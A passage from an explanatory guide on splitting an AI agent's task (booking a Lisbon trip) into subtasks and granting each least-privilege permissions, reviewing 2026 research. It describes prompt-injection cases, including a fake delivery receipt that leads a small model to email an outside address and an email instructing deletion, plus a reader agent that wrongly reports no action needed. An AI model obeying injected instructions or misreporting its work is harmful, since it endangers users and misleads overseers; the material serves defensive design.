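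The seven subtasks divide the work mainly into three phases, which are searching, choosing and paying. S2 and S3 find the options but cannot buy them. S4 compares the options and needs no account access. S5 and S6 both use the card, but by then the seller and price are fixed, and neither involves searching. Ana can also see the flights, the hotel and the €1,380 total together before she approves anything.

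| | "Flights" and "hotel" | S1 to S7 |
|---|---|---|
| When the card is available | From the first search | Only in S5 and S6 |
| What the paying agent also does | Searches and chooses | Nothing else |
| What Ana sees before the first payment | The flights | The whole plan |

Dividing by phase has its own drawbacks. Information has to pass between more subtasks, and a fare may rise between choosing a ticket and buying it. An agent that searches and buys in a single subtask would have less trouble with both.

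A designer can also split a goal by the data each subtask uses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that tasks needing a lot of private background expose more of it, while tasks needing none can go to agents the user trusts less. Searching for flights requires dates and the number of travellers, but buying the tickets also requires both travellers' full names. This is another reason to separate S2 from S5, and it would also justify splitting S7 so that the agent with access to the calendar cannot send email. Keeping S7 whole is simpler, since both halves only pass on the details of finished bookings, but it combines permissions that a cautious designer would keep apart.

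### Splitting until each result can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose a rule, "contract-first decomposition", for when to stop splitting. An agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent should keep splitting the task until every piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test.

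"Organise a trip to Lisbon" doesn't meet this requirement, because no simple check would show that the trip was well organised. Most of the seven subtasks meet it. For S5, the airline's confirmation should show two passengers, the right dates and a price of €620. For S4, the prices should add up to no more than €1,800. For S7, the new entries should be in the calendar and the email in the sent folder.

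The rule works less well for matters of taste. It is hard to check whether Ana will like the hotel, and splitting S3 into smaller searches doesn't make it easier. The assistant could look for a rating above eight and a short walk to the river instead, but it would be checking its own idea of what she likes. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that subjective tasks usually need a person to state their preferences and respond to drafts, so the assistant stops splitting the hotel task and asks Ana.

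The framework lists eleven characteristics an agent should consider when deciding how to split a job. They are how easy each part is to check, how complex, critical and uncertain it is, how long it will take, what it will cost, what resources it needs, what constraints apply, whether its effects can be reversed, how much private context it needs and how subjective success is.

Subtasks that look alike can differ in these characteristics. S3 and S6 both concern the same hotel, but a bad search wastes a few seconds, while a bad booking may cost €760. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on tasks that can't be undone, and they count emailing an outsider as one. By that standard, the message to Ben in S7 needs more care than its modest content suggests.

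They propose that the agent draw up several possible splits, estimate each one's cost, duration and chance of success, and then write a specification for every subtask. Each specification should state the role of the agent doing the work, its resource limits, how often it must report progress and what proof of competence it must have. Because this takes effort, they suggest a complexity threshold below which an agent should simply do the task itself. S1 surely falls below it, since looking up five days in a calendar takes less work than specifying the job for someone else.

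Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments with it. It is unclear how accurately a model could estimate the resources that competing splits would need, or where the floor is. The ScienceWorld results lend some support to the general idea, because steps with one observable outcome also performed best there.

### When subagents delegate again

An agent that receives a subtask may split it further and give part of it to another agent. This is sometimes sensible, but an agent may instead pass on its whole task with the same instructions. If the next agent does the same, the chain can grow without any agent doing the work.

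In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a safeguard in their coding agent, Volt. To create another subagent, a subagent must fill in two extra fields, `delegated_scope` for the part of the work it is handing over and `kept_work` for the part it will still do itself. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly. An agent responsible for S3 could therefore ask another agent to look up the cancellation terms of five hotels while it compared their prices and locations, but it could not hand over the entire hotel search.

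The rule doesn't apply to the main agent, which has to be able to delegate, or to agents that only explore and read, because they cannot create subagents. An agent may also divide its work among several subagents running in parallel without filling in the fields, since this does not by itself create a chain.

The rule does not guarantee that the chain will end. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that it does, even without a fixed limit on the chain's length, because every agent has less to do than the one above it. But the model whose behaviour the rule is meant to control also writes the text in the fields, so an agent could keep only "review the result" for itself each time and pass on practically everything else. They saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but it consisted of classifying and counting items in long texts, which Volt does mainly with a separate tool for processing lists.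 They also did not run the system without the rule for comparison.

The rule still seems useful as an easy way to catch the most obvious failure, and it leaves a record of who was supposed to do what. But it concerns only the amount of work, so a subagent with a smaller task could still receive all the permissions of the agent that created it.

### One agent or several

Ana's assistant could use a single agent to work through all seven subtasks of the trip in one conversation, with the agent's permissions changing from step to step. It could also use separate agents that pass each other short messages.

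Yu and colleagues compared these options in a way that separates the effect of the split from the effect of having several agents. They used three set-ups with the same limit on the total number of steps:

- an ordinary single agent, which received the whole task;
- a single agent that followed a prepared sequence of subtasks and could see everything from the earlier ones;
- several agents that followed the same sequence, each seeing only its own subtask and a short message from the agent before.

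Each set-up ran with three models on five tests. TravelPlanner counts twice, once for common sense and once for the user's stated requirements. Several agents together outperformed a single agent with the same split in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

Their explanation is that a short message has both a benefit and a cost. Suppose agent *i* has accumulated the material *M*ᵢ and sends the message *m*ᵢ. They write the gain from using separate agents as

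*Gain* = *H*(*M*ᵢ | *m*ᵢ) − *β* Δᵢ(*m*ᵢ).

The term *H*(*M*ᵢ | *m*ᵢ) is the amount of material that the message leaves out, which spares the next agent clutter. The term Δᵢ(*m*ᵢ) is the part of that material the next agent needed. The weight *β* rises with the model's ability, because a strong model can find what it needs among the clutter, so it gains little from a shorter message and loses more when details are missing. A weak model is easily distracted by old search results, so it benefits from a short message even if some details are missing.

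Yu and colleagues did not measure *β*, and they judged from the structure of each test how much a message would need to contain. The formula is therefore better at explaining the pattern of results than at predicting the size of a gain. The results do fit the formula. With the weakest and middle models, several agents usually did better than one agent with the same split, but with the strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, most gains were small and some turned into losses. The table gives Qwen3.5-27B's scores out of 100.

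| Test | Ordinary single agent | Single agent, same split | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld, with worked examples) | 99.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 44.7 | 45.3 | 45.0 |
| Office software (WorkBench) | 63.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| Web research (WideSearch) | 63.0 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | 15.0 | 16.7 | 19.4 |
| TravelPlanner, stated requirements | 43.3 | 48.9 | 25.6 |

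A developer would normally be choosing between the options in the first and last columns of figures, and the case for several agents is weaker in that comparison. Several agents did clearly worse on household tasks and on meeting the stated requirements of trips. Splitting a task can itself do harm, as Yu and colleagues found when they gave a single agent the prepared sub-instructions for the household tasks, this time without worked examples, and its success rate fell from 90.3% to 70.9%.

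Systems with multiple agents did best when the subtasks were largely independent. In WideSearch, each agent fills in its own part of a table and needs nothing from the others. Anthropic's research system does similar work and also outperformed a single agent.

The travel failures show what happens when subtasks do depend on one another. One request set a limit of $1,400 for three days in Tucson, but as in the Pittsburgh example, none of the subagents' records contained the budget. With Qwen3.5-27B, the separate agents produced a trip costing $1,599, while the single agent following the same split had the limit and stayed within it. But with GPT-4o-mini, the middle model, the separate agents produced a valid plan and the single agent left out accommodation.

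WorkBench compares a single agent with separate agents that divide the work by phase. A "reader" gathers facts with search tools, and a "writer" acts on them with tools that make changes, much as S2 to S4 prepare for S5 and S6. The separate agents did worse with all three models, which makes this the hardest result to reconcile with dividing work by phase.

In one task, set on a Thursday, the user asked for a deadline of "next Friday", which the test counted as 8 December. With Qwen3.5-27B, the reader put 1 December in its message. The message had no place for the user's original words or the current date, so the writer could not detect the mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, the reader worked out the right date but then tried to create the task itself. The software blocked this because the reader had no permission to make changes. The reader interpreted the refusal as meaning that nothing could be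 done and reported that no action was necessary, so the writer did nothing.

Restricting the reader's tools had worked as intended, but the job still failed because the reader did not understand that another agent would finish it. A message from S4 to S5 should therefore include the flight numbers, dates, passengers and price, and preferably Ana's own wording. The agent doing S4 should also know that it shouldn't buy anything and that another agent will.

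For Ana's trip, S2 and S3 are the best candidates for separate agents because neither search depends on the other and each can return a short list of options with prices. The agent that handles S4 should have both lists and the €1,800 limit. The strongest model in these experiments is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and if the trend continues, newer models will benefit even less from having the clutter removed. But Yu and colleagues measured only whether the agents completed the task. A developer might still give S5 and S6 to a separate agent to keep the card away from the agents that search the web, even if this slightly lowers the success rate.

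## Working out the permissions each subtask needs

Each subtask in Ana's trip except S4 uses one or two tools, and most tools can do more than the subtask requires. Before a subtask starts, the assistant or its developer has to decide which operations to allow:

1. List the operations the subtask will perform.
2. Find the grants that would allow all of them.
3. Choose the smallest of those grants.
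4. Decide when it ends.

S7 creates events for the trip in Ana's calendar and sends Ben one email with the details. For creating events, the closest match in Google's *CalendarScopes*, a list of calendar permissions for developers, is "See, create, change, and delete events on Google calendars you own". The assistant only needs to create events, but this permission also lets it see, change, and delete them. For the email, Gmail's permission to send is enough, and it doesn't include reading. Both permissions can end once the events are in the calendar and the email has been sent.

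The list of operations depends on how the plan passes information between subtasks. S7 receives the flight times and the hotel's address from S5 and S6. If S7 had to find the confirmation emails in Ana's inbox instead, it would need permission to read her mailbox, which Google controls more tightly than sending, even though Ana's calendar entries and the email to Ben would be the same.

The permission a subtask needs also depends on what information it requires. S1 checks whether Ana is free from 14 to 18 May. Google offers one permission to view only her availability and another to view the events themselves. The first is enough for S1 and doesn't reveal that she is seeing a doctor on 15 May. But with only that permission, the assistant can't tell a doctor's appointment from a lunch she would happily move, so it has to ask her about any clash.

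### Where to set the limits

A permission can be narrow in several ways. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer should apply least privilege. For S6, which books the €760 hotel, they would work as follows:

- Tool inventory: which tools the agent can see. The agent for S6 sees the hotel booking tool and the card, but no email tool.
- Invocation: whether the current step needs this call. Booking a room makes sense in S6, but not while S3 is still comparing hotels.
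- Arguments: the values in the call. The hotel should be the one chosen in S4, for two guests and four nights, at €760.
- Data: how much of the result goes back to the model. The agent needs the booking reference and the address, but not Ana's full card number.
- Delegation: what another agent may receive. If the agent for S6 asks a subagent to look up the hotel's check-in times, the subagent doesn't get the card.

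Limiting only the tool inventory leaves an assistant with fewer tools, but each is as powerful as before. In S6, the assistant could still book any hotel at any price. Sharma and colleagues' task-scoped authorization works mainly at the argument level, because it compares the values in each call with the user's instruction.

Limiting individual calls may not control what an agent learns by combining their results. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data and infers a relationship that no single source would have revealed. They describe possible remedies, such as tracking where information came from, but no settled solution.

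### What common frameworks check

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools. The framework's default settings matter because some developers never change them.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. The audit looked at what happens after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. All three let the developer control which tools the agent can use, but none checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorized.

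Checking a value's form does not establish that the value is correct. LangChain, for instance, commonly checks that a tool's input has the right structure, which would catch a missing account number but not a well-formed number for the wrong account. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict which payment actions are available, but within those restrictions it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplied.

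The audit covers only default settings and public code. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may perform some that the public code doesn't show.

Dantuluri and Sundi, in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization in any of the three. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, so they have an interest in the result. But the two analyses agree on LangGraph, the only framework they both cover, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still describes framework defaults as lagging behind, based on Mellafe Zuvic's audit.

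A developer who relied on these defaults could prevent the agents that search for flights and hotels from accessing Ana's card. But if the agent for S6 tried to pay €1,760 instead of €760, the framework would allow the call.

### What makes one grant smaller than another

Choosing the smallest grant requires a way to compare grants. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) compares them using tables from Google and Microsoft that list the operations each permission allows.

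For a permission *s*, let *M*(*s*) be the set of operations it allows. A grant *F* is a set of one or more permissions. Its footprint *A*(*F*) is everything that the agent can do with them:

*A*(*F*) = the union of *M*(*s*) over all *s* in *F*.

A task *T* is also a set of operations. A grant is sufficient for the task if its footprint includes all of them:

*T* ⊆ *A*(*F*).

Grant *F* is at least as small as grant *G* if *A*(*F*) ⊆ *A*(*G*), meaning that *F* allows nothing that *G* doesn't. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

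Suppose a calendar service has four operations: view, add, delete and share. A task needs only to view, so *T* = {view}. If the service offers one permission for {view} and another for {view, add, delete}, the first is smaller.

Suppose a subtask only needs to view a calendar, but the calendar service offers just two grants: {view, add, delete} and {view, share}. Either is sufficient, but the first would also let the agent delete every event, and the second would let it share the calendar with strangers. Both grants are minimal, since the service offers nothing smaller that would suffice. But neither contains the other, so there is no single smallest grant. Mathematicians call a collection of sets like this, in which none contains another, an antichain.

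Counting the operations would favour {view, share}, which has two instead of three. But that assumes every operation carries the same risk, and a user might reasonably fear disclosure more than deletion. The service could avoid this choice by offering a permission for only the operations common to both grants, which here is {view}. A company might not sell such a permission, though, especially when the overlap spans products it has always kept separate.

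### Two minimal grants for one task

Xu found that in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large amounts of data, an agent can read information about a project with either of two permissions, and both are minimal.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

A method is one operation that a service offers to other software. The `bigquery` permission allows about half as many methods as the read-only permission and reaches fewer services, but more than twice as many of its methods can change something. A company might prefer `bigquery` if it mainly feared leaks across its systems, but would probably choose the read-only permission if it mainly feared damage to its data. Xu counted 61 methods that can change something even under the read-only permission. Xu classified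 methods by the type of web request each one uses, with exceptions for some that only read, so a few may be in the wrong category.

To find out how common such cases are, Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables. For Google, each task consisted of all the methods for one type of resource, and 3.2% of the 2,822 tasks had no unique minimum. For Microsoft Graph, which other programs use to reach services such as Teams, the share was between 29.8% and 33.3% across three kinds of authorization. The 33.3% comes from only 24 tasks, but the other two figures each come from at least 450. Xu links Google's lower rate to its more finely divided permissions.

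These percentages don't measure how often a working assistant has this problem, since real users may ask for different things. The tables also list methods but not which calendars, files or accounts a permission covers. Accounting for those limits could only add more incomparable cases.

Minimal grants for the same task can differ widely in how much they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Microsoft gives most of its permissions a privilege level from one to four, but the level often doesn't distinguish between such grants. In one pair, both permissions are level four, although one gives access to 355 endpoints (the addresses at which software requests an operation) and the other to 11.

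Xu compared grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether they include administrative functions. In 28.7% of the incomparable pairs from Google's resource tasks, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders, as they do for BigQuery. The people responsible for the data therefore have to decide which risk matters more.

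### How six models chose

Xu also tested six frontier models from different companies. In one experiment, Xu gave each model a Microsoft task and a set of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and asked it to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, an almost perfect score by the usual measure of over-granting.

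They chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one. Nearly all of these choices still met the mathematical definition of minimal, because a grant can be larger than another on every measure without containing it. For example, a grant with 355 operations can be minimal even if another has only 11, as long as the larger grant lacks one of those 11 operations. The definition alone is therefore too weak a standard for an assistant. A sensible additional rule would be to reject any grant that is larger than another option on at least one measure and smaller on none.

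In another experiment, where all the options were minimal, models that saw only the names of the permissions chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. This rose to 79.9% when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. When they saw these counts, three of the six models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53.1% to 76.5% of decisions.

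The models chose permissions from a prepared list, which is easier than what an assistant normally does. An assistant may have to write its own request, and can ask for a permission that doesn't exist or forget one it needs. How well models work out permissions without a list, particularly for subagents, is a separate question.

### Computing a minimal set with MiniScope

Software can also make the choice. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that sits between an assistant and the user's accounts:

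1. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and MiniScope groups them by service.
2. For each service, a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that allows all the calls.
3. If the user hasn't already granted these permissions, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow each one once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
4. The agent receives a temporary token instead of the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions and adds the real credentials only if the call passes.

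The solver has to consider all the calls in a plan together when it chooses permissions. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. For example, either `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly` lets an agent read a calendar's basic details. If another call in the plan needs `calendar.readonly`, adding the narrower `calendar.calendars.readonly` to read those details would be redundant.

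MiniScope therefore considers all the calls to a service together. For each permission *v*, it sets a variable *x*ᵥ to 1 if the permission is in the set and 0 if it isn't. It then solves this problem:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

such that, for every call, Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 over the permissions that allow it.

The second line ensures that at least one chosen permission covers each call. Zhu and colleagues base the cost on the number of methods a permission allows, but a developer can use a different measure. If the user has already granted some permissions, the solver keeps them and finds the lowest-cost addition.

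A cost function lets the solver pick one option even when several are minimal. For the BigQuery task, a cost based on the number of methods would favour the permission with 286 methods, and the user would never learn that an alternative had fewer ways to change data. Xu suggests showing the user the alternatives. That seems worth doing when their risks clearly differ, but a choice between two technical permission names would mean little to most people. Ana might be able to choose between "can change your data" and "can see more of it".

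Counting the methods a permission allows can also be misleading for calendars. Zhu and colleagues found that Google's permission for events on all the user's calendars allows fewer methods than its permission for events on calendars the user owns, so by method count it is the smaller one. MiniScope could therefore choose it for S7, which would let the assistant edit events on calendars that Ana shares but doesn't own.

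MiniScope also works only from the plan it receives. It finds the least access the plan requires but doesn't check whether the plan requires too much. If the agent's plan for S7 included a search of Ana's inbox, MiniScope would prompt her to grant the smallest permission for reading email, and she would have to notice that the request was unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes making privilege part of planning, so that the agent could consider it before choosing a tool.

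User approval is still a useful safeguard when something changes the agent's plan. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to request permission to delete, and the user can refuse.

This protection doesn't cover the arguments of a tool call, such as an email's recipient. Once Ana had allowed the assistant to send email, MiniScope wouldn't stop it from writing to someone other than Ben. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit so that users don't have to approve every recipient separately.

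When the researchers had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models chose the same ones as the solver for 70% to 83% of requests, and open models did so for 20% to 34%. MiniScope increased task time by 1% to 6%.

They also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their listed tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to modify and delete emails, although the product described it as read-only. Both companies may have changed their connectors since the study in December 2025. Still, these were mainstream products, and the excess permissions didn't depend on any decision by a model.

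### Choosing permissions one step at a time

MiniScope can choose permissions only for calls that have already been planned. An assistant that plans as it goes can't supply all its calls in advance, so it might collect more permissions than the whole job requires. Suppose the first step could use a permission for {view, share} or one for {view, add, delete}. The assistant takes {view, share} because it has fewer operations. If the second step needs to add an event, the assistant must also take {view, add, delete}, which would have been enough for both steps.

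Xu tested how often choosing permissions one step at a time gives a workflow more than it needs, using 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single Google service. When the software took the narrowest minimal grant available at every step, it ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Even when it took the widest minimal grant at every step, it ended with too much in only 5.5% of cases.

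A developer can set the permissions for each subtask when it begins, and the total granted will rarely be larger than if the assistant had planned everything in advance. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right permissions at any single step.

The test's results may not apply to other systems. Google's permissions are finely divided and fit inside one another, which keeps the excess small. Xu didn't run the test on Microsoft's permissions, where competing minimal grants are far more common. Each test workflow also used only one service, while Ana's trip involves several. That difference probably matters less, because a permission for her calendar can't replace one for her airline account, but it could matter with permissions that cover many services at once, such as `cloud-platform.read-only`.

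Once the assistant has split the work, the smallest grant for the whole workflow is also a poor choice, because it can give a subtask permissions it doesn't need. Suppose S1 needed to read Ana's events. S7's permission to see, create, change and delete events would cover both subtasks, so it would be the smallest grant for the two together. But if the assistant held that permission from the start, S1 would be able to delete events. With a separate grant for each subtask, S1 could only read them.

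### The permissions for the Lisbon trip

The table gives a separate grant to each subtask. The grants for S5 and S6 begin only after Ana has approved the purchases.

| Subtask | Operation | Resource | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | View availability | Ana's calendar | 14 to 18 May | When S1 returns the free dates |
| S2 | Search | Flight search service | Lisbon, two travellers, out 14 May, back 18 May | When S2 returns its options |
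| S3 | Search | Hotel search service | Lisbon, two guests, four nights | When S3 returns its options |
| S4 | None | None | None | None |
| S5 | Buy tickets | Airline account | Chosen flights, for Ana and Ben | After one purchase |
| S5 | Charge | Saved card | €620, for the flights | After one payment |
| S6 | Make a booking | Hotel booking service | Chosen hotel, two guests, four nights | After one booking |
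| S6 | Charge | Saved card | €760, for the hotel | After one payment |
| S7 | Add events | Ana's calendar | The flights and the hotel stay | When the events are in the calendar |
| S7 | Send email | Ana's mailbox | One message, to Ben | After one message |

No single system can enforce every limit in the table. Google's permission to view availability can't be limited to particular dates, and Gmail's permission to send can't be limited to emails to Ben. The assistant's developer has to request the closest permission Google offers and then add a check that compares each call with the limit in the table, because frameworks don't include this check by default.

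Most of the grants end after an event instead of at a fixed time. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the task is complete, or expire halfway through it. A one-hour limit on the card could leave it available for 55 minutes after a purchase that took five. A time limit is still useful as a backstop in case S5 never finishes. Surapani and colleagues also warn against ending permissions too soon, since users who have to keep renewing them may tell the system to remember their approval.

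### Counting what the assistant holds

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure how much unnecessary access an agent has over the course of a task. At each step, they count the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need at that moment. If *R*ₜ is the set within reach at step *t* and *N*ₜ is the set the step needs, then

*exposure* = Σₜ |*R*ₜ \ *N*ₜ|,

where the backslash means that the needed permissions don't count.

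Ana's trip uses eight different permissions: viewing availability, searching for flights, searching for hotels, buying tickets, charging the card, booking the hotel, adding events and sending email. Charging the card counts once, although S5 and S6 charge different amounts. The next table shows how many permissions an assistant would hold at each step under three arrangements.

| Step | All held throughout | Each kept from its first use | Each held only for its step |
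|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| S3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| S4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| S5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| S6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| S7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 28 | 9 |
| Exposure | 47 | 19 | 0 |

If a single agent has all eight permissions from start to finish, 47 of the 56 entries are unnecessary. The agent could charge Ana's card during all seven steps, although only two of them involve a payment. Granting each permission on first use reduces the unnecessary entries to 19. These are permissions the assistant still has but no longer needs, such as access to the card during S7, when the trip is already paid for.

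Yu, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 workflows of four to seven steps that they had written themselves. The average exposure was 26 when an agent had all the task's permissions throughout, 13 when it received each permission on first use and kept it, and zero when each permission expired at the end of its step. An agent with every permission in the relevant area, including those the task never needed, averaged 117.33. Some of these results follow from the definitions. For example, exposure would be zero in any workflow where each step has exactly the permissions it needs.

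The count treats every permission as equally dangerous. Keeping permission to view Ana's availability for six steps too long adds six to the exposure, while keeping access to the card for one extra step adds only one, though Ana would surely worry more about the card. The method allows weights for this reason, but somebody has to choose them.

A small experiment shows what can happen when permissions last too long. Yu, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2 7B, a small and now old model, a simulated mailbox and asked it to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the model sent the approved email, it received a false delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second one to an outside address. The model tried to send it every time. In the nine runs where it still had permission to send, the second email went out. In the three runs where the permission ended with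 the first email, the software blocked the second, and the model went on to archive the message as intended. The experiment tested a single workflow, and repeated runs produced the same sequence of actions, so it illustrates the attack more than it estimates how often one would work.

Ending permissions on time would not have helped if the false instruction had arrived before the approved email was sent. The model would still have had permission to send, and only a check on the recipient could have stopped it. S7's limits to Ben and to one message are therefore both useful.

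Current standards make it easy to keep permissions for too long. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, an agent's software should request only the permissions it needs and ask for more if a service refuses a call. But when it asks for more, it should also request its earlier permissions again, so that it doesn't lose access it might still need. Permissions therefore accumulate from their first use, as in the middle arrangement in the table. A developer who wanted each permission to last for only one step could give every subtask its own token and cancel that token when the subtask ended.

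All of this depends on knowing what each step needs. In the *CreepScope* workflows, the researchers wrote down the correct permission for every step in advance. Ana's assistant has only her message and a list of tools to work from. If it underestimates what S5 needs, a strict expiry rule will stop the purchase halfway through.

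## How accurately models assign permissions

A person who knew the plan for Ana's trip could write out the table of permissions by hand, but an assistant has to work out the permissions itself. When it gives a subtask to a subagent, it also decides which tools and files the subagent receives. In tests from 2026, leading models granted unnecessary permissions and left out necessary ones, sometimes in the same grant.

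### Scoring a grant

A grant can include too much or too little, so scoring it takes two numbers. If *N* is the set of permissions a subtask needs and *G* is the set the model grants, then

*precision* = |*G* ∩ *N*| / |*G*|

*omission rate* = |*N* \ *G*| / |*N*|.

S7 needs permission to add events to Ana's calendar and to send an email. Suppose the assistant grants permission to add events, read her mailbox and charge her card. One of these three is necessary, so precision is 33%. One of the two necessary permissions is missing, so the omission rate is 50%. Judging a model's accuracy requires both numbers. A model could avoid omissions by granting every permission, or get perfect precision by granting just one that is obviously needed.

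Knowing whether a subtask succeeded doesn't help much with either number. An agent with access to all of Ana's accounts could book the right hotel, and the booking wouldn't show that it could also have read her email. If the agent fails, it may have lacked a permission or simply reasoned badly. Even a full record of the agent's actions isn't enough, because an agent may open five files and use only one. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that such a record shows what a subagent accessed, but not what it needed.

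Evaluators have to decide what each subtask needs before they can score the permissions a model grants. There may be no single right answer, because some tasks have several minimal sets of permissions. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. They want tests to measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

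### Lead agents on ClawArena-Team

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model manages subagents. The benchmark has 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions. The lead agent can read only text and directly access only some of the files, so it has to delegate. For each subagent, it writes instructions and chooses a model, a set of tools and a list of permitted files or folders. Some folders are irrelevant decoys. Every lead agent uses the same small pool of subagent models, and software checks the results.

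The table gives percentages for seven of the twelve models.

| Lead agent | Rounds passed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8 | 69.8 | 45.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9 | 73.9 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6 | 79.0 | 37.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5 | 22.4 | 11.7 |

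None of the twelve models reached 50% on judging which of many files a subagent needed, so subagents typically received about twice as many files as they opened, or more. The models did much better where the rule was simple. For subagents that only needed to read, all but the weakest model scored at least 92% on withholding tools that change files.

These precision scores compare what the lead agent granted with what the subagent used, because the benchmark has no list of what each subtask needed. A lead agent would therefore get a perfect score if its subagent opened every file it received, even files the subtask didn't need. In the S7 example, precision would rise from 33% to 67% if the subagent read Ana's mailbox unnecessarily.

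ClawArena-Team also has no score for omissions. They can show up as failed rounds, or as attempts by subagents to open files outside their grants. GPT-5.5's subagents averaged 0.48 such attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 5.78, although the two lead agents had almost the same file precision. DeepSeek may have left out more of the files its subagents needed, or its instructions may have led them to look in the wrong places, but the count doesn't show which.

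Xiong and colleagues looked at finished runs and found that the extra access did not help with the work, since subagents never read the extra files or called the extra tools. A stronger test would be to narrow the permissions a model grants and see whether it still completes as many tasks.

### Learning permissions from written procedures

*From Procedures to Permissions* trains models to grant less access. It takes the correct permissions from agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts and reference material, for doing a particular kind of job. A skill describes the operations, tools and files that each step involves, so it provides a basis for granting access that doesn't depend on what an agent happened to open.

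They turned skills into training data as follows:

1. A language model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and invents a task that requires it. It creates the input files and writes a step-by-step procedure with the tools and files for each step.
2. A teacher agent carries out the task with the procedure in front of it. It delegates some steps and specifies what each subagent may access. Software enforces those limits, so a bad grant can make a step fail.
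3. A language model that hasn't seen the procedure judges the run. It checks that the result is correct, that the subagents stayed within their permissions, that the agent really used the skill and that the work looks natural.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the runs that pass and train another model to imitate them. That model has to infer the permissions from the task alone.

The researchers kept 2,871 of the teacher's 4,413 runs. Of the rejected runs, 895 had a wrong or incomplete result and 129 involved improper access to a protected file. To check the judge, the researchers had a different model, GPT-6 Sol, judge 100 randomly chosen runs, and its verdict matched on 91.

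The next table shows how Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, performed on ClawArena-Team before and after training. The last three rows show its results when the researchers left out part of the method.

| Training | Rounds passed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 59.9 | 35.4 |
| Full method | 56.6 | 73.3 | 59.5 |
| Teacher had no procedure | 53.5 | 63.6 | 38.3 |
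| No filtering by the judge | 49.2 | 57.7 | 30.5 |
| Grants deleted from the runs | 40.7 | 50.9 | 27.0 |

With the full method, the model passed more rounds while granting less access, so its earlier passes had not depended on the extra access it had granted. Its file precision was also higher than Claude Fable 5's 49.2%, although Fable passed many more rounds.

In the row without a written procedure, the model kept most of its improvement in passing rounds, but its file precision rose by only 2.9 points instead of 24.1. Training on a competent teacher's examples was enough to make it better at the work, but learning what to withhold depended almost entirely on the procedure. Training on two existing agent datasets, one for collaboration and one for tool use, lowered its file precision to 22.4% and 24.1%, respectively.

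The method is vulnerable to errors in the procedures, which a language model writes. If a procedure lists a file that a step doesn't need, the teacher may grant access to it, and the trained model may learn to grant unnecessary access too.

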